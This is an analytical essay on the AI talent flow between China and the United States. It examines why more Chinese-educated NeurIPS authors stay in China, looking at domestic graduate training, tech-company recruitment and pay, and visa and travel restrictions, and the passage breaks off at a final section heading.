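Nine of the ten universities where the most NeurIPS 2025 authors earned their first degrees are Chinese, City AM reports. Tsinghua, the largest, accounts for 4 per cent of authors, while MIT, the leading American university, accounts for 1 per cent, according to Phoenix. These figures are weak evidence that China now trains its researchers at home, because graduates of Chinese universities may still have gone abroad for further study.

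The share who went on to graduate school in China is more useful, and City AM puts it at around three-fifths. By far the most natural reading is three-fifths of everyone with a Chinese first degree, though the wording leaves some doubt. It can't be three-fifths of all the authors, since only about half of them began their careers in China. It could be three-fifths of the authors who stayed in China, but then about 41 per cent of Chinese-origin authors would have gone to graduate school there, and more than a quarter would have to be returnees or people with no graduate training.

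That is lower than the earlier estimate of nearly three-quarters, so training at home can explain less of the rise in the stay rate. On the same assumptions as before (90 per cent of those trained at home stay, and 10 per cent of those trained abroad return), raising the home-trained share from the third estimated for 2019 to three-fifths lifts the stay rate from 37 to 58 per cent. The measured rate is 69 per cent, so the move to Chinese graduate schools would account for about 21 points of the 32-point rise, or two-thirds.

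The other 11 points must come from something else. More people may be returning. If everyone else went to graduate school abroad, almost 38 per cent of them would have to be back in China. But some authors never went to graduate school, or haven't started yet. If these authors were a tenth of the total and nearly all in China, a return rate of 20 per cent would be enough. City AM reports that more researchers are coming back, attracted by salaries, research funding and government incentives.

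China may be training most of its AI researchers, but not yet most of its new AI PhDs. In China AI Atlas, only 40 per cent of the 2025 cohort, or 596 people, have Chinese doctorates. The Atlas selects its researchers differently and may count Hong Kong as outside China, and the three-fifths figure appears to include master's degrees. But if the Atlas is roughly right, most new doctoral graduates in its sample either trained outside China or have no recorded place of training.

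### Who accepts the explanation, and what they want done

虎嗅网 attributes China's lead over the United States mainly to training and keeping its own researchers, and treats its ability to attract foreigners as unproven. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues more broadly that the rise of Tsinghua and Peking University has reduced the advantage of studying abroad, which once felt necessary. It goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", because the Hoover Institution found American affiliations among the team.

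People who broadly agree about Chinese training draw different conclusions for American policy. The Brookings commentary treats recruiting foreigners as a short-term workaround. It recommends that American schools stop sorting children into mathematics tracks so early, and that the country give academic achievement some of the prestige it gives sport. The Hoover Institution argues that American research institutions should work to earn their advantage instead of assuming it, since China can now produce frontier researchers who never pass through the United States.

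In the Washington Post, Ma recommends revoking the order from Donald Trump's first term that restricts the entry of some Chinese graduate students. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries that if fewer top Chinese students come for doctorates, fewer will stay as postdocs and professors. Lee says this loss may eventually exceed the number of established scientists who leave. Both arguments depend heavily on students staying to work where they take a doctorate. If most do, turning one away can mean losing a researcher for decades.

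In the Carnegie study, Ma and Binyi Yang say more graduates are likely staying because China's AI industry has more jobs and American visa rules are tighter. Ma doesn't present better training as the reason. Huang says China expanded its AI programmes because it was building an industry to absorb the graduates. Chinese universities may therefore explain the supply of researchers even if something else explains where they live.

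### Weak degrees and surplus graduates

A university can open an AI degree much faster than it can hire people qualified to teach it, so many of the new programmes are probably weak. Critics have also long complained that Chinese education relies too much on standardised tests and rote learning. According to the Brookings commentary, this criticism is partly right, but even a small proportion of very good graduates is a large number in a system this big. China expected 12.22 million graduates across all subjects in 2025.

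I think that reply works for the stay rate, which covers people who get papers into a selective conference. A bad AI degree program in a provincial city puts almost nobody in the sample, so it can't change the rate much. The reply doesn't work for the claim that Chinese training now equals American training at the very top. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations are the most cited group in the Hoover Institution's study. They average 4,108 citations, while the median for the whole pool is 681. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, and older researchers have had longer to collect citations, but these figures give no reason to think that an American doctorate has stopped being an advantage.

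The supply of ordinary graduates may also exceed demand. The official urban youth unemployment rate passed 20 per cent in 2023, before the government revised its method, and analysts quoted by Brookings blame part of it on a mismatch between graduates' skills and the available jobs. This could affect the stay rate indirectly, because more students apply for master's degrees when jobs are scarce, and some of them go on to do research. The share of researchers trained at home would then rise partly because jobs had become harder to find.

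### Do students choose the degree or the country?

The most serious difficulty is that the ablest students may choose where to study by where they hope to work. The 90 and 80 per cent figures would then look much the same even if the degree itself had no influence on where graduates work, and a rise in home study would result from students' growing preference for careers in China. AJ Cortese, another of MacroPolo's researchers, told MIT Technology Review that elite researchers generally want to work in the most cutting-edge places, which gives some reason to expect that some of them choose a university with a later job in mind.

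Shvadron and colleagues also found signs of sorting after graduation. Graduates who stayed in the United States for at least five years had 3.7 per cent more scientific citations per paper than those who left, and 10.4 per cent more citations in patents. The more successful scientists were probably more likely to stay, although being in America may itself have helped their careers. They also cite earlier research in which immigration policy had a large effect on how many graduates stayed, which suggests that where people study doesn't determine where they end up working.

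Defenders of the training explanation have a good answer to part of this, which is that new doctoral places can matter even if they don't change where anyone wants to live. Fifteen years ago, a student who wanted to live in Beijing might still have gone to Pittsburgh for a doctorate because it had the better laboratory. Some of those students then found jobs, partners and collaborators in America and never went back. Students who can get a good doctorate in Beijing no longer have that reason to leave.

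But such students were also the most likely to return. The simple comparison implies that if 100 more students train at home, 90 end up working as researchers in China instead of ten, a gain of 80. If 40 of those 100 would have come back anyway, the gain is only 50. The two-thirds calculated earlier is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of what Chinese graduate schools have done on their own.

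A better test would follow students who accepted an American doctoral place, lost it because of a visa refusal or the border closures of 2020, and studied in China instead. These students had wanted to leave, so if around 80 per cent of them now work in China, the place of study probably has a strong effect of its own. Researchers would still have to check that the same visa rules weren't keeping them out.

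## The case that pay, computing power and early recruitment keep graduates in China

Better doctoral places explain at most about two-thirds of the rise in the stay rate, and some students may have chosen those places because they already wanted a career in China. The second explanation is that Chinese technology companies give students less reason to go to the United States. They approach promising students years before graduation, pay them well as interns and give them access to far more chips than a university can. The best graduates can now start on pay that few American employers outside the leading AI laboratories would offer a beginner.

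Some analysts think companies recruit early partly to keep graduates in China. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026) cites Guo, of the consultancy Hutong Research, who says that finding people young helps to stop them leaving for the United States. Guo also thinks companies search so widely because they don't know which skills will matter and fear missing someone important. We can't tell from these motives whether the recruiting changes where students end up.

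### From a published paper to a job offer

Zhou Tianming, the doctoral student whom China Newsweek followed, is 24 and in his second year. In June 2026 he attended CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in Colorado. Researchers present papers there during the day, and in the evening companies including Intel, Nvidia, ByteDance and Tencent take over restaurants, some with Michelin stars, and invite young researchers to dinner. Zhou applied for more than 30 dinners, got into ten and went to three, hosted by Alibaba, Intel and the model start-up MiniMax. At the dinners, company researchers and interns ask the guests about their work, and the guests find out what each company is building and how many chips it has.

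Companies may approach a student more personally if the student's paper fits a team's plans, as Tencent did with Zhou. Students in Liu Zhiyuan's laboratory at Tsinghua had dinner at the home of Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, who discussed the details of their papers with them. ByteDance also awards scholarships. At the 2026 ceremony, Zhu Wenjia, who helps lead post-training, gave what STAR Market Daily's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026) called a rare account of how the company develops its models.

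The next step is a paid internship. In 2024 Zhou joined the autonomous-driving department of a large technology company as an intern, on about 350 yuan a day. In 2025 he moved to teams working on large models, where his pay rose from 400 to 1,000 yuan a day. In the second half of 2026 he is due to join another leading company's talent programme on 2,000 yuan a day. That is about 40,000 yuan ($5,900) a month, more than many permanent employees earn.

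The chips may matter to Zhou as much as the money. He could use a hundred or more H20s at one company, and he also once trained models on a cluster of 44 machines. China Newsweek says each machine had 32 H200s, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, which would make about 1,400 in total. Machines of this type normally hold eight chips, so the true number may be nearer 350, but very few university laboratories could give one student even that many.

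The four papers he wrote during internships will help him with any later employer, including a university. The company gets cheap attempts at the risky research that its permanent staff avoid. Suppose five interns, who by Zhou's estimate together cost about as much as one employee, each try a different approach with an independent one-in-five chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single attempt.

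Zhou says neither he nor the companies expect a student two or three years from graduation to stay after one internship. The companies want the student's knowledge of current research now and hope the student will consider them later.

The last step is a place in a campus talent programme or an ordinary graduate job. Getting one at ByteDance usually takes three to five technical interviews and one with the personnel department. Its Seed team opened applications on 1 April for people graduating between September 2026 and August 2027, so some could apply sixteen months before they finished (ByteDance Seed, 2026). Du reports that DeepSeek started in late June and Huawei in July. Applications for American doctorates usually close around December, and the universities reply in the spring. A final-year undergraduate can therefore have a firm offer from a Chinese company before applying abroad,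 though it is unclear how many then decide not to apply.

Internships may also raise the measured stay rate without changing where anyone lives, because access to company chips helps students in China write papers good enough for NeurIPS.

### The talent programmes and their size

ByteDance's Top Seed is the best documented of the programmes. It started in May 2024 and sought about 30 doctoral graduates from the class of 2026, according to 环球网's *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*. On ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* page, the company promised interns the same resources as full-time staff, free choice of research topic and encouragement to publish.

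A broader scheme, also open to people with bachelor's and master's degrees, has absorbed Top Seed for 2027 graduates, according to ByteDance Seed's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* page. On the new page, ByteDance still promises enough chips but doesn't mention letting interns choose their topics. 环球网's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026) reports that the scheme has about 100 places worldwide. Some of the increase from 30 must come from the wider eligibility.

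The programme also offers some graduates and outstanding interns "Doubao shares", a kind of virtual stock named after ByteDance's chatbot. Virtual stock normally pays out according to the value of a business without making the holder a legal owner. 环球网 describes the current grant price as very good value, but much of its article reads like a company announcement, and outsiders cannot easily check the price.

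Tencent's equivalent is Qingyun, which offers graduates individual training plans and posts in its core businesses. Alibaba has Alibaba Star, and the online retailer JD.com and the delivery company Meituan have their own schemes. Recruiters have also started looking at schoolchildren. Tencent runs a training camp for 13- to 18-year-olds, and some companies contact olympiad medallists before they reach university. Chen Guangyu, a 16-year-old from Shenzhen, joined Moonshot in 2025 after an internship in Silicon Valley and became joint first author of a paper on model design.

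The elite programmes are small. Even if all 100 of ByteDance's places went to new doctoral graduates, they would take only about 7 per cent of a group the size of China AI Atlas's 2025 cohort. Ordinary internships reach many more students. Yicai's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns* reports that Tencent plans to take more than 10,000 interns in 2026, Baidu more than 5,000 and ByteDance more than 7,000, of whom over 4,800 would work in AI research and development. Most of these interns will never train a frontier model, but an internship can still show students that they could get a good job in China.

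Top Seed also started too late to explain most of the change. The stay rate had already risen by 20 of its 32 points by the 2022 conference, so the present programmes could have affected only the last 12. Companies were hiring before that. Tencent took 5,000 graduates in a recruitment drive in 2020, according to TechNode (2025). But demand hasn't grown steadily. Campus hiring at Tencent slowed in 2024, before the company announced 28,000 additional internships in April 2025.

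Some graduates who join Chinese platforms will leave China. ByteDance Seed's locations for new graduates include Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so a student can work for a Chinese platform and still count as having left.

### What the companies pay

Most pay figures come from recruiters, journalists and professors, because companies seldom publish their offers. Yicai's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* (2026) reports that doctoral graduates of the best laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities can get packages of several million yuan a year from large technology companies. The Top Seed figures in the table come originally from LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet.

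| Group | Year | Pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Seed graduates | 2024 | about 1.5 million a year | LatePost, in China Newsweek |
| Top Seed graduates | 2025 | 3–5 million a year | LatePost, in China Newsweek |
| ByteDance campus recruits, some core posts | 2026 | over 6 million a year | LatePost, in China Newsweek |
| Master's graduates of Liu's group, large models | 2026 | can exceed 1 million a year | China Newsweek |
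| New graduates, large-model algorithm engineers | 2026 | median of 27,329 a month | 51job, in Du |
| New graduates, AI data trainers | 2026 | 8,977 a month | 51job, in Du |

LatePost's figure for 2026 is credible because Liu gives nearly the same one for his own doctoral graduates, several of whom joined ByteDance. The evidence for the Qingyun figure is weaker. Yicai gives a range of 1 million to 3 million yuan or more in the longer Chinese version of its article, but only as a number circulating online.

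Part of the eighteenfold gap between the best-paid beginners and ordinary graduates with a similar job title exists because the figures count different things. The packages that Yicai describes include shares and options, while the monthly salary excludes these and any annual bonus. If half of a 6-million-yuan package were shares, the cash part would be about nine times an ordinary graduate's annual salary.

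The jobs are also very different. Nearly 30 per cent of the 6,352 companies in the 51job survey, or about 1,900, recruit AI staff on campus, and very few of them can afford heavy pre-training. A typical "large-model algorithm engineer" probably adapts an existing model to a company's own business, while the people paid 6 million yuan help decide how a company builds a new one.

Mistakes in that work are expensive. Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University who was once selected for Top Seed, told Yicai that a single experiment can use from a few hundred to several thousand chips and cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan. Preventing one failed run a year could easily save enough to cover a researcher's salary of 6 million yuan. Yang thinks even 20 million yuan would be reasonable for some core researchers.

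The founder of an AI start-up, speaking under a pseudonym, made a similar argument about efficiency. He estimated that Alibaba's Qwen models use several hundred thousand chips, worth nearly $10 billion. A new method that did the same work with 1 per cent fewer chips would save about $100 million in hardware. Over five years, that is around 135 million yuan a year, enough to pay more than 20 salaries of 6 million yuan. The founder is an outsider, but the saving would still be large if his estimate were off by half.

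Few people can do this work, and companies bid against each other for them. Maimai, a professional networking site, estimates there are about four openings for every high-performance computing engineer. In December 2025 ByteDance told staff it would raise annual bonus spending by 35 per cent and spending on salary adjustments by 150 per cent, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%*.

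Many good graduates fall between the two extremes. The Tsinghua master's graduate in the People's Daily Online article had offers from ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and said many of the internet companies' offers for algorithm jobs were above 1 million yuan a year. The graduate joined Meituan's talent programme instead because they were interested in applying large models. When several employers in China offer that much, graduates already have a strong financial reason to stay, and the type of work can decide which one they join.

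That middle group probably affects the stay rate more than the people paid 6 million yuan. Su, of the Economist Intelligence Unit, said in an article summarised by ChinaTechNews that the huge packages are exceptions. They may still influence people who never get one, just as a few famous footballers persuade many boys to train.

### Frontier work without leaving

The most advanced AI models were American, which gave ambitious students a reason to leave China that no Chinese salary could remove. DeepSeek weakened that reason in January 2025, when it released a model that appeared to rival American ones at a much lower cost. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said that no returnees from overseas had worked on its earlier V2 model, though Zegart and Johnston's data on DeepSeek's authors suggest he overstated this. Liang added that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but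 that perhaps the company could produce such people itself.

In Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney predicted that DeepSeek's success would encourage more science and engineering graduates to look for work in China. Zhang compared DeepSeek with the first Chinese internet start-ups, which attracted strong graduates who might otherwise have gone abroad or joined multinationals.

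The prediction is plausible, but the 2025 stay rate barely tests it. Researchers submitted papers for NeurIPS 2025 about four months after DeepSeek's release, and nearly all of them had chosen their graduate school or current employer before the release. If DeepSeek's example keeps many people in China, the effect should appear mostly in later conferences.

Chinese companies appear to give newcomers important work. According to ByteDance Seed's recruitment page, an employee with less than a year's experience helped build the pre-training architecture for its video model Seedance 2.0, and an intern used reinforcement learning to combine several specialist abilities in its main model. Recruitment pages select success stories, but Yang also told Yicai that many interns hold important roles in ByteDance's research teams and may take part directly in training models, although Zhang Chi's experience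 there was more mixed.

Graduates can also now work under people with Silicon Valley experience. Yao Shunyu, also known as Vinces Yao, took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Princeton, then worked at OpenAI. Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025, when he was not yet 28, and put him in charge of the departments that build its language models and the systems they run on. It has since hired Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, to work on models that combine images and language (Zheng, 2026, *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*). Wu Yonghui, who heads basic research at ByteDance's Seed, came from Google.

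A headhunter with 14 years in the business told China Newsweek that since 2023 clients have asked specifically for people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies often give these recruits central jobs and move aside the people who held those jobs.

Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up showed that such returns are still rare, so returnees add very little to the stay rate directly. They probably matter more as managers, because a doctoral student who once had to go to California to learn from someone who had built a leading model may now be able to do so in Shenzhen.

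Some of the most publicised hiring moves people between jobs within China, as when Guo Daya left DeepSeek for ByteDance. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cites a LatePost report that Guo could earn an average of 100 million yuan a year at ByteDance, depending on the value of the stock options. According to an article on the investor site Futu, a ByteDance executive called the report inaccurate and said that the Seed team had a unified salary system. Such competition can help keep people in China only indirectly, by raising what others can expect to earn there.

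### American pay is still higher

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million (about 10 million yuan) per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). The best packages for new graduates in China come to around $890,000, including shares. The OpenAI average covers some 4,000 employees at every level, and a few very large grants probably raise it, so a new graduate there may get much less. I still wouldn't expect a Chinese platform to outbid OpenAI for the same person.

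Typical pay is higher in the United States too. The expected average starting salary for American computer science graduates in 2026 is about $81,500, compared with about $48,600 for the median large-model engineer in the 51job survey.

Taxes and living costs change the pay comparison more for some people than for others. The top rate of income tax is 45 per cent in China and about 50 per cent in California (combined federal and state), so tax closes little of the pay gap for the highest earners. Rents are far lower in Beijing than in San Francisco, which could offset much of the difference in pay for someone on $48,600 but matters little to someone on $890,000.

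Pay in China can keep graduates there without matching the highest American salaries, since most graduates don't have an offer from OpenAI. It only has to be high enough that moving abroad no longer seems worth the trouble. The top packages at ByteDance have roughly quadrupled in two years, and its chief executive, Liang Rubo, said in January 2026 that the company should keep its pay ahead of the industry leaders in every market where it operates, according to TMTPost's *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*. Zhou mentioned a former member of his research group who earns 3.5 million yuan a year abroad in a peripheral job on a company's main model team. That is within the range LatePost gave for Top Seed graduates in 2025. One secondhand example is thin evidence, but it suggests that the pay gap between China and abroad can be small for people at the same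 stage of their careers.

Many students also make the important choice earlier, when they decide where to do a doctorate. They then compare what students earn in each country. Zhou's 40,000 yuan a month would be about $71,000 over a full year, more than American universities normally pay doctoral students. Doctoral students in America can also earn a lot from internships, but usually only in the summer. Zhou is unusually successful, and in 2024 he was earning less than a fifth as much per day.

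### Long hours and short careers

Chinese technology companies are notorious for "996", a schedule of nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. The Supreme People's Court declared the practice illegal in 2021, but long hours remain common. These hours are a reason to prefer a job elsewhere, though less so for AI graduates, because researchers at American AI companies often work very long hours too.

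Job insecurity may be the bigger drawback. Yang told Yicai that doctoral graduates from Peking and Tsinghua go straight into core work and replace the previous generation, and that somebody cleverer may replace them two years later. He expects the shortage of AI talent to ease within five years, as universities produce more graduates and companies train more staff. If he is right, today's salaries are a poor guide to what students starting a doctorate now will earn.

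That risk was one of his reasons for not making his career at a company. Top Seed was not enough to keep him in China, and after his doctorate at Peking University he took a postdoctoral post at Princeton. But he then returned to Peking University to teach. Zhang Chi also ended up at a Chinese university, so graduates can avoid the platforms without settling in America.

### Fewer chips than in America

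Computing power explains why researchers in China join companies better than it explains why they stay in the country. Chinese technology platforms have far more chips than Chinese universities, but the leading American companies have more and better chips than the platforms. A researcher who only wanted to work on the largest training runs would go to the United States.

Students mostly care about the chips they can use themselves. An intern with a hundred H20s in Beijing may be better off than a doctoral student who shares a few faster chips in an American university laboratory. In July 2026, ByteDance invited 100 scholars and doctoral interns to apply AI to scientific problems, and it listed ample computing power as the first benefit, ahead of pay, according to IT之家's *字节跳动启动Seed STEM科学家计划，邀请100位学者推动AI加速科学发现* (2026). The company also lends some computing power to university projects, Yang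 says, which can bring students into contact with it before they apply there.

Even inside ByteDance, the fastest chips go to the main model teams. Chinese companies may also be finding it harder to keep offering graduates computing power. They have used data centres abroad to get access to Nvidia chips they could not import. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

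The rule is only a few weeks old, so it can't explain the stay rate so far. If it cuts the supply of chips, companies will probably keep enough to train their main models and first take chips away from exploratory work, much of which is done by interns. An internship would still pay a student like Zhou well, but it might lead to fewer papers.

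## The case that leaving China has become harder

The third explanation for part of the rise in the stay rate is that some graduates would have gone to the United States, even with a good offer from ByteDance, if leaving were still as easy as it was in 2015. Since 2018 the American government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to enter the country and less comfortable for them to stay. In 2026 China also began to control foreign travel by some of the people who build its best models.

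The barriers matter more together than separately because an American career depends on a series of permissions. A student needs a funded university place, a visa, often another visa after a trip home, permission to work after graduating, and then a longer-term work visa. Someone choosing a doctoral programme at 22 has to consider all five steps. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 77 per cent. If the chance at each step falls to 90 per cent, the chance of completing all five falls to 59 per cent.

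### Student visas

In June 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students, in fields such as robotics and aviation, to one-year visas instead of the usual five-year ones. A student whose visa has expired can normally stay and finish the degree, but needs a new one to return from a trip abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long renewal delays from that year, along with talk of banning Chinese students completely.

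Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump issued on 29 May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers from entering the United States if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The order exempts undergraduates and people in fields that officials consider harmless. The government has never published a list of the institutions, but universities generally assume that it includes seven with close ties to the defence industry, among them Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Joe Biden's administration kept the order.

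A student's choice of university at 18 can therefore rule out an American doctorate at 22, even if the student has never done military work. The order probably matters less at Peking and Tsinghua, which are not among the seven. The order mainly stops people from arriving, but by September 2020 the State Department had also used it to cancel more than 1,000 visas, including those of some people already in America.

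US visa policy for Chinese students became harder to predict in 2025. In May the State Department announced that it would "aggressively" revoke their visas. But in August Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then in the country. By the end of the year, the administration had begun revoking the visas of students with ties to China's government, according to KrASIA.

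Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon (2026) in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. His breakdown by subject implies a total of about 266,000 in 2024–25, a fall of 28 per cent. The largest group, about 63,000 students, studied mathematics and computer science. These figures cover every level and subject, so they are only a rough guide to trends among AI students. Some of the fall comes from students who could have gone to America but preferred somewhere else.

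### The border closures of 2020

In February 2020 the United States barred foreign nationals who had been in China during the previous two weeks, and China restricted inbound travel in March. American consulates in China suspended routine visa services and did not resume student visa interviews until May 2021. Students admitted for autumn 2020 had to postpone, take classes online from China or find another university.

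Chinese students already in America risked not getting back in time for the next term if they visited their parents. China reopened its borders in 2023, but Sheehan and Zhuang report that in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 per cent of what it was before the pandemic.

The closures were temporary, but they may affect careers for much longer, because people tend to stay where they earn their doctorates. A student who gave up a place at an American university and started a doctorate in Beijing in 2020 could easily still have been there in 2024.

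The timing also fits, since the stay rate rose by 20 points between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, faster than in the following three years. But researchers submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2022 in May of that year, so the closures could have changed the choice of graduate school only for authors who started in 2020 or 2021. If these were a quarter of the Chinese-origin authors, if 60 per cent of them would otherwise have gone abroad, and if the closures kept half of those at home, the stay rate would have risen by 7.5 points. A quarter is a generous assumption, because new graduate students publish less than older ones, yet it leaves well over half of the rise unexplained. Established researchers who went home during the pandemic could account for some of the rest, but most of those already in America in 2019 were still there six years later.

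### Prosecutions and suspicion

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Several of its best-known cases against academics instead alleged that researchers had failed to disclose links to Chinese institutions when applying for American grants. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a researcher at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a trial that had ended without a verdict. The department closed the initiative in February 2022 and accepted that it had contributed to a perception of bias.

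Few researchers faced charges, but many more felt under suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Chinese engineers and researchers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of friends or colleagues.

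The survey recorded how university researchers felt, which is only indirect evidence of what AI researchers in companies did. A professor who feels profiled may still prefer Stanford to any job in China. The prosecutions also most directly affected people with American posts and federal grants, who had the most to lose by moving. The prosecutions may have had a larger effect on students in China, if professors and friends in America advised them not to come, but I know of no measurement of this.

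### Work visas, grants and withdrawn offers

The usual visa for skilled workers in America is the H-1B. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought in from abroad, where fees had previously been a few thousand dollars. The order was initially set to last one year. The government later said that the charge did not apply to most people already in the country who switched from a student visa. An employer therefore had to pay it to hire a Tsinghua graduate directly from Beijing on an H-1B, but usually not to hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford.

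OpenAI could easily afford the fee for a researcher it badly wanted, but a university would have to pay more than many postdocs earn in a year. So the fee probably had its greatest effect in keeping out people who had trained in China and wanted an academic job in America.

Changing the rules for foreign graduates already in the United States would affect many Chinese researchers. Simon reports that in 2023 Chinese nationals made up nearly a quarter of participants in the scheme that extends science graduates' permission to work after their degrees. They also made up 12 per cent of approved H-1B workers in the 2023 fiscal year.

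A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that people with O-1 visas, which are for extraordinary ability, would probably be safe, but was not sure what Trump would do. Another student it interviewed, who studied sensors with military uses at the University of Florida, found the atmosphere tense but was still considering applying for permanent residency and joining an American defence company.

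Research funding affects an earlier step, admission to a doctoral program. American universities usually pay science doctoral students a stipend, much of it from their professors' federal grants. When a grant ends early, the professor can take fewer students. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science, cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half for 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut, but several universities had already reduced doctoral admissions. This affected applicants from every country, though foreigners have fewer other sources of American funding.

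Universities have also come under pressure to admit fewer Chinese students. In March 2025 the chairman of the US House committee on China wrote to six universities, including Purdue, in Indiana, asking for details of their Chinese students. Students and staff at Purdue later said that administrators had withdrawn departments' offers to Chinese graduate applicants. Applicants who lose a place this way never reach a visa interview, so visa statistics don't include them.

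The work-visa fee and most of the other 2025 changes came too late to affect that year's NeurIPS authors, who had submitted their papers by May. If these changes keep many students in China, the effect should appear at later conferences.

### China's limits on foreign travel

China has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state companies, some of whom have to hand in their passports. Until recently it had looser rules for people at private AI companies. Some engineers had to report trips abroad but did not necessarily need approval, and in 2025 the authorities advised leading founders and researchers against travelling to the United States but did not forbid it, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

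A dispute over the start-up Manus came before the stricter rules. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China while it investigated. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel limits were not necessarily connected to the case.

Bloomberg first reported the travel limits on 26 May 2026, in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before they travel abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, so a fairly junior researcher could need approval when a more senior colleague does not.

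All of this comes from people who spoke anonymously. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list, how someone gets off it or how often officials refuse a trip.

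Bloomberg published a second report on 28 September, again based on unnamed sources. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, reports that the limits were extended to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who need approval even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list. The sources expected the authorities to add more people over time.

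China has also published new rules on leaving the country, which are easy to confuse with the approval system. Xinhua released the text on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a citizen from leaving who has broken rules on exporting goods or technology in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the article sets limits of six months to three years for other kinds of exit ban but no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, with exceptions such as when doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

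These rules punish a breach, whereas the system Bloomberg described requires people who have done nothing wrong to get approval before they leave. 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the rules create no general requirement for approval to leave. The published law therefore doesn't confirm the anonymous reports, but it doesn't contradict them.

Experts disagree about how far the rules reach. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-security organisation, thinks they provide a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one reported in the Manus case, even where nobody has broken export controls. That reading seems broader than the wording of Article 4, but officials will decide how to apply it. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says the scope is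 wide and only actual cases will show outsiders how China uses the rules.

*Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that China's new outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, also limit how companies send technical staff abroad. This could make it harder for a Chinese company to move a team to Singapore, as Manus did.

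### How travel limits could drive people away

The travel limits can't have affected the stay rate in 2025. They could raise it in future by stopping established researchers from leaving, but they might also lower it. ThePrint suggests that engineers who want an international career may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad before officials consider them important enough to restrict. A new graduate would then have a reason to leave at 24 instead of working at DeepSeek for five years and deciding later.

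The limits also make the most interesting jobs riskier to accept. Someone who joins a team training a frontier model can't know whether good work will put them on the list. If it does, they will need approval to attend conferences abroad, where researchers meet collaborators and other employers. The September report gives recruits another reason to hesitate, since a spouse who studies or works abroad could eventually need approval too.

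Chinese graduates abroad may be the hardest to persuade to work in China. KrASIA describes a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance in late 2025, partly because frontier work was possible in China too. The student could reasonably have expected then to return to America if the job went badly, but would now have to consider that a successful career in China might make returning difficult.

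Some graduates may stay in China but avoid the companies where the travel limits are most likely to apply. Taking a university post may not avoid them, since China already restricts travel by some leading academics, but a job building ordinary AI products probably carries little risk. Most graduates will never be important enough for the list, and those who might be are the ones companies pay millions of yuan to hire.

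### Most researchers already in America have stayed

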